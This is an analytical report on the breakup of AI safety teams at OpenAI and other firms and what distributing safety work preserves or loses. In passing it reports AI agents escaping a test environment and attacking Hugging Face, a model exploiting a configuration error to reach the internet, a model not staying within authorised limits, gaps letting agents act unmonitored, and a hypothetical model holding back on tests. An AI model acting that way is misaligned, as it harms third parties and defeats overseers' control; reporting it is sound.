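OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling a future AI system smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. The company publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", meaning computing power, mostly from graphics processors.

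In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work all said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI gave each team a regular allowance, which it reviewed every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Superalignment's allowance was far below 20%, and company leaders routinely refused its requests for more. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. McGrew and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

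The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. According to a summary by Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That is well below 5% a year but would be consistent with a plan to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year.

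The percentages may also refer to different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure could be a share of its later total. If the company's computing power had doubled by then, 1% to 2% of the new total would equal 2% to 4% of the old one, which is still less than OpenAI promised. OpenAI had until 2027 to make up the difference, but it closed the team after ten months.

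In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model helped to control a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Leike also wrote, when he resigned, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

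Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever left the board and, according to people who knew the team's work, stopped directing its research. He had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the team had been short of it from the beginning. If that is right, OpenAI failed to deliver what it had promised even while Sutskever, a co-founder, was on the board.

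Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned later the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

The research agenda changed too. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by describing an approach to safety that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Superalignment was set up mainly for the latter, so its members could have stayed at OpenAI doing safety research and still had little time for the problem the company had hired them to solve.

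Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by August 2024 in what it called an exodus of safety researchers, including John Schulman, another co-founder. It isn't clear how many of the eight had belonged to Superalignment. Schulman joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost his expertise to a competitor.

Former employees also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit documents. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Without those sources and Leike, the shortage of computing power might never have become public.

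### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised the company on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness*, the team also created the company's five-stage scale of AI progress.

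Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after six years and that OpenAI was breaking up the team. A group that studied AI's economic effects moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members went to various teams, and Brundage arranged for Mission Alignment to take over some of their projects.

In his farewell statement, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company would be ready in time was a separate question. News reports often quoted the statement as a criticism of the closure without these qualifications. He left because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too strict for him, he wanted more independence, and he had already told the executives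 and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

A team that advises executives mainly affects governance capacity, and its members can't easily keep advising them from separate departments. An economist under Chatterji could continue the same research, but a policy researcher who joined a product team might no longer have a reason to brief the board. OpenAI didn't publish the team's size or its members' new jobs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the advice continued.

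Altman announced OpenAI's Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader, to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A month later, the team took on projects from AGI Readiness. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved all seven members to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. Any project that came from AGI Readiness had therefore lost its team twice in about a year and a half.

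Achiam had also left the company by August 2026, according to the Financial Times' list of departures cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The effect of closing Mission Alignment is difficult to judge because press reports give so little detail about its daily work. A team that promotes a mission might review launches, advise executives or write speeches, and the effect of losing it would depend on which of these it did.

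### Preparedness and its changes of leader

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In its statement for the summit, OpenAI said the team would do the research and monitoring behind its Preparedness Framework, alongside an existing Safety Systems team that worked on the safety of current and future models.

None of the three people who have led OpenAI's Preparedness team stayed in the post for a year. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that other researchers on the team left soon afterwards. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Madry and gave up the role around March 2025 to work on healthcare applications of AI. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time.

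When Candela's move became known in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that several teams, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had therefore spread out this work more than a year before the Financial Times reported the change.

The head of preparedness post then seems to have stayed empty for about ten months. OpenAI advertised it in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000 a year (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). In February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would take the job, calling him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and saying they would work together on company-wide changes. Scandinaro left the post less than six months later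 but stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems, which TNW described as a narrower brief.

Frequent changes of leader are harmful in a job like this because much of what the leader needs to know is specific to the company. A new head has to learn which tests give misleading results, which product managers respond to warnings, and what the managers promised the previous head. If that takes four months, someone who leaves after six has had two months to use the knowledge. Experienced staff below the leader can partly make up for this, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of them stayed.

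### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026, shortly before Scandinaro changed jobs, OpenAI put its safety teams under the same executive as research. According to Stan, who cites a report by Wired, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

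Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and run safety systems since 2024. His work covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

The new structure makes Glaese responsible for both research progress and the teams that may want to slow it down. If a safety test would delay a training run by three weeks, she can decide what to do without telling anyone above her. This is the opposite of what the Columbia investigators recommended for NASA. It could also conflict with the European code of practice if OpenAI gave Glaese the code's support and monitoring role while she ran research.

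The merger could also have strengthened the safety teams, if Glaese gave them earlier access to new models and more computing power. Superalignment's experience suggests that a safety team benefits greatly from a sponsor with a say over computing power. The memo, as Wired described it, sets out who reports to whom but not how much computing power each team gets.

### What OpenAI and the Financial Times dispute

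The Financial Times and OpenAI both say that senior staff now handle the Preparedness team's subjects separately. OpenAI's statement lists research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that can improve itself.

Press reports disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still existed after the end of July 2026. Engadget first repeated the Financial Times's account, then apologised for inaccurate information and wrote that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). It gave no source for this. TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

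OpenAI's April 2025 statement may explain part of the disagreement. If several teams already shared the work by then, the company could truthfully say that little changed in July 2026 apart from the leader. A reporter who learned that month that there was no longer a single team with its own head could also truthfully call it disbanded. This explanation is only a possibility, since the Financial Times may have known about other changes that OpenAI's short statement didn't address.

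In its reply, OpenAI also didn't name a new head of Preparedness, give the number of staff, or explain whether people working on different risks share an agenda. It did say that all the research leaders report to Jain, whom it called its head of safety, without the word "interim". She can therefore see the results on every subject, which partly answers TNW's original concern that no single team had a complete view.

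Reporting to one person may not be enough, though. Suppose a new model scores just below the warning level on biology, and a week later just below it on cyberattacks. Each research leader sees one result that is close to the warning level but acceptable. A team that discussed both results might suspect that the model was holding back on tests in general, and rerun the tests under different conditions. Jain could make the same connection, but only if both leaders tell her about a result that didn't trigger a warning.

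### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI became visibly more cautious in the two months after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It had also just changed its safety teams.

In early August, OpenAI restricted work on its next model because of concern that the model's hacking abilities had reached the Critical level in the company's framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused efforts to train its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare models for release.

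In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to tighten security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

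Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These decisions show that OpenAI still had some governance capacity after the reorganisation, since someone could stop expensive work and did so more than once. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that it hadn't known whether other developers applied comparable standards. The company had an interest in emphasising this harm because it was arguing for safety standards that would also bind its competitors. But stopping the training of its best models for even 11 days must have been expensive.

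The August decision doesn't show that the reorganisation was harmless. TNW points out that OpenAI didn't say who made the decision. The research leaders under Jain may have recommended it, in which case the new arrangement was working. Or executives may have acted because an attack on another company had brought public criticism and questions from politicians, and a firm can notice a problem that has become international news without having a good safety team. The old team may also have produced the tests behind the decision, since a test designed in spring can still give a result in August.

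The incidents don't show that the reorganisation did harm, either. The attack on Hugging Face happened before OpenAI allegedly disbanded Preparedness, so the disbanding can't have caused it. The September incident came afterwards, but it resembled the July one, which happened while Scandinaro was still in charge. OpenAI's models also became more capable throughout the year, which would probably have tested the company's defences whoever ran its safety teams.

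Counting pauses is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose a firm's old safety team would have caught nine in ten serious problems, and the new arrangement catches only six in ten. If the firm had one serious problem last year and has ten this year, it will probably have gone from one pause to six. The firm would look much more careful to an outsider, although it now misses four problems where the old team would have missed one.

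OpenAI's internal records might show, for each pause, who first raised the problem, how long the warning took to reach someone who could act, and whether anyone senior had rejected it earlier. Comparing those delays before and after July would give better evidence of the reorganisation's effects than the pauses themselves do.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI's own staff had either missed the weaknesses or left them open, though the review doesn't show whether a different team structure would have done better.

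### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company told him this only verbally and gave no details. He believed he was actually fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Developers can often read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, and Korbak considers this one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too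 much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), an investigation found that the three dismissed employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. The company gave no further details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The reason for the dismissals could also matter legally, because SB 53 bans retaliation.

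After losing their jobs, the three researchers wrote and published a letter appealing to the groups that are supposed to oversee safety at OpenAI. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists the recipients as the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. The letter made the dispute public, but the researchers had no way to insist on an answer.

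Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost someone who had acted as a gatekeeper in Cohen and Levinthal's sense. Korbak could explain the company's systems to METR and METR's work to his colleagues. His replacement will need time to learn both. Wang warned that the remaining employees would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. If they drew that conclusion, OpenAI could lose access to outside knowledge even though it had fired only three people. Nobody has published evidence on how the remaining employees reacted.

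Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI gave access to four outside assessors, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, settling disputes and publishing results. These could help protect an employee who answers an assessor's question, depending on how the company applies them.

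The same month, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, ITPro reported. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet. If the case goes to trial, the state may obtain internal documents on who warned whom, which would be better evidence than anything now public.

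By December 2026, Altman and Brockman were proposing that every developer be required to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed agreed levels of capability. They left open who would enforce this, and suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different companies' scores are hard to compare, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own. Such a rule would therefore depend heavily on each company's own safety staff to produce the evidence and to notice when a score was misleading.

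### xAI and Anthropic

The Verge reported in February 2026 that former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were unhappy with its attitude to safety, and one described its safety organisation as dead. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and dismissed the idea of a separate department that exists to reassure outsiders.

Musk's reply doesn't directly contradict the former employees, since a company where safety is everyone's job may have no working safety team. It also raises the problem of a goal that is nobody's main job, which Kalev and colleagues described in diversity programmes. An engineer at xAI might care a great deal about safety but have no time to read new research on attacks and no authority to delay a colleague's launch. The evidence about xAI is thinner than that about OpenAI because it comes from a few unnamed former employees and one executive's short reply.

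Anthropic, by contrast, has transferred about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, about six times as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team had when it closed. Their work differs from Superalignment's. Security engineers can stop a thief from copying a model or an agent from leaving its test environment, and reliability engineers keep a service running, but neither job necessarily involves studying why a model tries to escape. The transfer should therefore improve Anthropic's safeguards more than its research on dangerous behaviour. Its effect on release decisions depends on whether the engineers have a say in them.

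Anthropic also delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. A company that pauses before anything has gone wrong needs staff who can recognise a risk without an incident, though from outside such a delay can look the same as OpenAI's pauses.

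## The reasons firms give, and whether distributing the work preserves it

Firms have given four main reasons for splitting or closing safety and responsible-AI teams: they wanted the staff closer to products, they were reorganising anyway, they needed to be more efficient, and they thought safety should be everyone's job. Former employees and outside commentators more often blame commercial pressure, release dates or conflict over a team's findings. These explanations can overlap, and a firm can damage a team's work while sincerely trying to improve it.

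### What the firms said

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said they were bringing safety work closer to the people who build their products. Meta gave this reason in November 2023. In October 2022, John Montgomery told Microsoft's Ethics and Society team that its central hub was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities" to product teams, according to Platformer's recording.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the fullest version of the argument in July 2026, when the company merged safety with research. He said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He also told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety harder to coordinate than ever.

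When OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, it said that a fast-moving company reorganises routinely. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI. OpenAI also said the members had moved to similar work in other roles, but it did not name the roles. If its description of the team is accurate, OpenAI probably lost little testing or technical research by closing it.

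The evidence that firms cite efficiency as a reason is weaker. TNW reported in August 2026 that OpenAI called its changes to the Preparedness team "streamlining", while Sam Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests" before the company went public. But OpenAI, in its own statement, denied disbanding the team and didn't mention efficiency. At xAI, Elon Musk said in early 2026 that the company had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He was explaining a wider restructuring in which several founders left, not the loss of a safety team in particular.

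In February 2026, Musk also gave the clearest statement that safety is everyone's job. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, summarises him as calling safety teams powerless and fake. Musk has a point about some of them, but he didn't explain why a firm should close a powerless team rather than give it more power.

### What former staff and outsiders say

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, accused the company of ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", TNW reported. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". Fortune described the company as shifting away from safety research and towards products.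 On this account, a firm can lose almost half of its specialists through individual departures, without having to give a reason.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, put more weight on release dates. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches in three and a half years and described a culture of "perpetual sprints". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reported his argument that the company was moving from launch to launch without enough care, and that AI developers should plan more like nuclear power plants. Robinson had an unusually close view of what happened before launches, but he was criticising how OpenAI works in general and did not explain why it closed any particular team.

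Outside commentators have made similar arguments about other companies. Fortune (2023) wrote that Microsoft's closure of Ethics and Society could easily be seen as removing "bothersome friction" during intense competition. ITPro suggested that Meta broke up its team to catch up with rivals in generative AI. Both interpretations rested largely on the timing of events.

Allegations of conflict over findings mostly concern individuals, such as Timnit Gebru at Google and Tomek Korbak at OpenAI, whose employers dispute their accounts. A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank has also sued xAI, claiming it fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A disagreement about findings could also lead a firm to close a whole team, but this would be hard to prove because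 managers are unlikely to record it as the reason.

### Telling a stated reason from a real one

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what a firm did before and after a cut.

| Possible main reason | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Moving staff closer to products | Specialists see models earlier and get more of them changed |
| Routine reorganisation | The firm breaks up other teams about as often |
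| Streamlining or cost | Spending on safety falls, and the firm makes similar savings elsewhere |
| Safety is everyone's job | Engineers get time for safety work, and it counts towards their pay |
| Commercial pressure | Money, staff or computing power moves from safety to products |
| Release dates | The team had delayed launches, and reviews become shorter after the cut |
| Conflict over findings | Managers knew about an unwelcome finding before they decided, and treated its authors worse than comparable staff |

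Timing is the easiest of these clues for outsiders to get, but it is weak evidence. Robinson's 12 launches average one every three and a half months. If OpenAI had spaced them evenly, any cut would have fallen within two months of a launch, whatever the reason for it.

A record made before the decision, or when managers announced it, is much more useful. On the Microsoft recording, Montgomery first said the company was moving much of the team because executives were demanding speed, and described the change as an evolution towards product teams only after employees objected. In private, Microsoft therefore attributed the change to commercial pressure, and it planned to respond to that pressure by moving closer to products.

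Cost is a less convincing explanation for the October transfers, since most of the staff stayed on Microsoft's payroll. It may explain more of the final closure, which came during company-wide layoffs. But seven salaries were a tiny expense for Microsoft, which had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it won from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

An investigator could also compare safety teams with other teams at the same firm. Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that OpenAI broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the staff into broader research and product groups. OpenAI said this would speed up progress and that robotics remained part of its long-term plans. Chen took over the robotics research, as he had taken over safety research in July. Senior managers in charge of revenue, operations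 and applications also left or stepped back that year. OpenAI evidently reorganises many parts of the company, which makes its explanation for Mission Alignment more believable.

Routine reorganisation could do more damage to a safety team than to a robotics team, even if the firm had the same motive for both. A robotics researcher and a product manager both want a robot that works, so putting them in one group creates little conflict, but a safety specialist may have to tell the same manager that the product isn't ready.

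Outsiders with access to employees could learn more than any of these comparisons show. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted as assessors in November 2026 are studying its models and safeguards, not its reorganisations, but they might notice if safety staff had stopped talking to each other. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen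 the arrangement. For now, a specialist whose new manager gives her no time for safety work would struggle to tell Apollo without her employer knowing.

### The case for distributing the work

Closeness to products is the strongest reason firms give for distributing safety and responsible-AI work, because it plausibly explains how safety could improve. Under a distributed model, the staff who do this work belong to product or research teams and report to those teams' managers, rather than belonging to a central team that handles it for the whole firm.

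Central teams often lack information, as the interviews with ethics staff showed. A specialist who works beside the engineers might hear one of them complain about a strange result months before anyone thought to send it to a review board. She is also more likely to know which fixes are easy, and the engineers are more likely to believe her when she says a fix is necessary.

A central team can also make it easier for engineers to disown a problem, because they may reasonably assume that finding dangers is the safety team's job. TNW notes that warnings can stay with a central team instead of reaching someone who acts on them, and that many security organisations have moved their analysts into engineering teams for this reason. It gives no figures on how well that worked.

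*Making the Right Thing* (2025) offers some support from research on how companies choose which AI products to develop. It argues that firms often treat ethics as an extra task on top of normal work, so staff skip it when a deadline is close. In its own study, practitioners compared several product ideas at once and considered ethical risks alongside commercial goals. Ethical risks often dominated the discussion, and the practitioners rejected some ideas mainly because of them. But a firm loses little by rejecting an idea at that stage, and the same people might have decided differently about a finished product with a launch date.

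Chen's point about faster releases also matters. If a firm doubles the number of models it releases, a central team of the same size has half as much time for each. Managers will either wait for the team or find ways around it. Specialists inside the product groups can work on several models at once, if the firm has enough of them.

Finally, some central teams have little influence to lose, as the reports about Meta's team suggest. One former member working alongside an engineer with influence over the product could conceivably have changed it more than the whole team had.

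### A risk that two specialists see separately

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. A specialist in the group that builds tools for scientists tests it on biology. She finds that it can explain much of how to produce a dangerous virus, but that a user would still need materials that suppliers sell only to laboratories they have checked. She judges the remaining risk acceptable. A specialist in the coding group tests the model's ability to break into computer systems. It fails against banks and power companies but often succeeds against small businesses with poor security, and he judges that acceptable too.

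Some of the suppliers are small businesses with poor security, so a malicious user could use the model to get around the check that the first specialist relied on. Both specialists tested their own subject competently, and either result would look acceptable to a manager who read only that one.

In a central team, the two would probably discuss their results with the same manager, and one of them might ask how well the suppliers protect their systems. But a large central team may also divide its work by subject, or receive the model too late to consider the question.

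In a distributed model, each specialist reports to a different product manager. Their first shared manager may be the chief executive, who sees two short summaries that both recommend release. The specialists might still connect their findings, but only by chance, such as in a conversation over lunch.

In a mixed model, the firm keeps a small central team and puts a specialist in each product team. The specialists run the tests, and two or three people in the central team read all the assessments and look for conflicts between them. They can find this conflict only if the biology specialist has written down that her conclusion depends on the suppliers' checks, because with only a score they would know no more than the chief executive.

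| | Central team | Distributed model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a risk that crosses products | The team, if it gets both results in time | Nobody in particular | The centre, if specialists record their assumptions |
| Who keeps up with outside research | Members divide the subjects between them | Each specialist, in whatever time the product leaves | The centre, with specialists following their own subjects |
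| Who sets the specialist's pay and promotion | The head of safety | The product manager | Either one, depending on the firm |
| Who can escalate | The head of safety | The specialist, usually through the product manager | The specialist or the centre |

The difference in pay matters when somebody wants to delay the model. The cyber specialist might hear about the suppliers and ask for two weeks to test an attack on a typical one. If his product manager sets his bonus and is judged on the launch date, the delay could cost them both money. A specialist in a central team can ask with less personal risk, but he may wait days for an engineer's help. Under a mixed structure he has two bosses, and he will probably listen more to the one who decides his promotion.

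Distributing specialists across product teams can also make it harder to keep up with outside research, though this problem develops more slowly. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the specialists are well placed to apply new knowledge because they know the product, but they have less time to acquire it. If nobody coordinates their reading, two specialists may follow the same popular papers on attacks while neither reads about how suppliers check their customers. A small central team could read more widely and tell each specialist what matters. Unlike most product engineers, the specialists would have the background to understand it.

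OpenAI's current arrangement doesn't fit any of the three columns. Its research leaders for different risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, so the first shared manager of the two specialists in the example would be a safety manager. That is an advantage over a fully distributed model. But in the structure OpenAI set up in July 2026, Jain reported to Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If Jain wanted to delay the model, the next two managers above her would both be people who also run research.

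### What experts and practitioners prefer

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether firms should centralise responsible-AI management in one function instead of spreading it across several (*Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*). Six agreed or strongly agreed, but 11 of the 12 favoured some combination of central and distributed management in their written answers, by the magazine's count.

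The experts' scores and explanations didn't always match. David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation strongly agreed with centralising, but he thought each department should put the rules into practice. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF recommended nearly the same arrangement, a central function with final accountability that relies on responsible practices across the organisation. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising. She argued that a single procedure for every project can work badly for complex ones, and that everyone involved in development should take part.

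The panel's answers are opinions. Nobody compared firms with different structures or measured what happened to their products, and with only 12 panel members, one changed answer would move the result by about eight percentage points. Several members worked for companies such as H&M, Salesforce and Telefónica, which face different risks from a developer of the most advanced models. The answers are still useful as a list of what experienced people worry about.

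One of the magazine's warnings applies to any mixed model. A central team needs clear rights to make decisions, or it will have responsibility without authority. If the team oversees every use of AI, projects will queue for approval, but if it oversees only officially recognised AI projects, it may miss risks elsewhere.

Practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study also wanted elements of both structures. They considered it helpful to have specialists inside product groups and accountability spread across teams, as well as internal review boards and research groups that raise awareness across the company.

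*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) gives a better idea of what happens without a strong centre. It examined organisations with several semi-independent business units. Some had principles for the whole group, but people treated them as reference points rather than enforceable rules. Local teams interpreted the principles differently depending on their field, region and project stage. Central staff often supplied templates and training without requiring anyone to use them, and teams were more likely to use resources built into software they already used. The study doesn't show which interpretation led to less harm, and some local differences may be sensible, since a hospital tool and a shopping assistant don't need the same tests.

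### Conditions for distribution to work

A firm that distributes its specialists could keep much of what a central team does if it also met most of these conditions:

- Someone outside the product group sets the specialists' pay and promotion. The product manager can comment on their work but can't punish them for delaying a launch.
- Specialists have protected time for safety work, including reading outside research and meeting other researchers, and managers can't take that time back before a deadline.
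- All specialists write their results in a common record of risks, along with the assumptions behind them and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.
- A named person reads the whole record before each major release and has time to question the specialists.
- Specialists can take a concern directly to someone with stop authority, without their product manager's permission.
- A few tests and reviews are compulsory everywhere, and engineers can run them in the software they already use.

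Nobody has tested this combination of conditions at an AI firm. The conditions follow from the problems practitioners described and from the experience of other industries. A separate manager, protected reading time and a small centre would also use up some of the savings of a firm that distributed its team to become leaner.

Keeping a common record is probably the least demanding condition, but it is easy to do badly. Busy specialists may copy last month's entry, and a manager may discourage them from writing down doubts that a court could later read. Protected time is easier to check, because a firm can compare the hours it promised with the hours specialists spent.

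Microsoft met some of the conditions when it moved its Ethics and Society staff, because it still had a central Office of Responsible AI and a review process for sensitive uses. OpenAI has described a shared line of management for its risk specialists, but not a common record or protected time. Meta said too little for outsiders to judge. In their public explanations of these changes, none of the three firms said who would set the specialists' pay.

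## What a firm loses, keeps and can rebuild after a cut

A firm can still draw on a safety specialist's knowledge if she moves to a product group. If she leaves the firm, it keeps only what she wrote down, built or taught to someone else. Nobody has measured how much of a safety or responsible-AI team's knowledge survives the team's closure. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how shipyards and ambulance companies lose knowledge, and from what former team members did next.

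### What leaves and what stays

Suppose a developer closes a six-person team that tested whether the firm's AI agents would reveal customers' passwords. The firm keeps the test software, 200 test scenarios, a 30-page guide and a rule that every new agent must pass the tests before release. An engineer from another group can run the tests the next morning.

Fifteen of the scenarios stopped working when the firm redesigned its login page, so every agent now passes them. This isn't in the guide, but the old team knew it and checked those cases by hand. The team also knew that one product group tended to submit an outdated version of its agent, and that a researcher at a nearby university would usually warn them about a new attack weeks before publishing it. The engineer accurately reports that the agent passed 196 of 200 scenarios, but the old team would have known not to rely on that result.

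Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put all of it into words. A firm can preserve some of it in routines, which Pedota notes may outlast the employees who first had the knowledge. If the team had taught the product groups to confirm the agent's version before every test, the groups would probably have kept doing so after the cut.

A firm loses more with each departure when its records are poor. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that details of the company's safety procedures were "very siloed". The employee could never really tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. This is one anonymous account, but colleagues with so little information would struggle even to list a departed specialist's duties.

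The interviews with ethics staff showed that a team can also lose the trust of product managers in a reorganisation. The intern who had three bosses in three months told Ali and colleagues that his employer seemed to run constant A/B tests on its own staff and structure, as it did on its platform. A reorganisation can be harder to reverse than a test of a web page. A firm can restore its old organisation chart in a day, but a product manager who used to call the safety team before changing a feature may already have stopped doing so.

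### How quickly organisations forget

A shipyard usually needs less labour for each new ship, because its workers learn from the previous ones. Researchers had commonly measured this learning by a yard's total output to date, which assumes that the yard never forgets anything. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that this measure greatly overstates how long learning lasts. They used an equation that allows for forgetting:

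**K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)**

Here K(t) is the yard's stock of knowledge in month t, and q(t−1) is its output in the previous month, used as a measure of new experience. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that the yard keeps from one month to the next, so if λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing.

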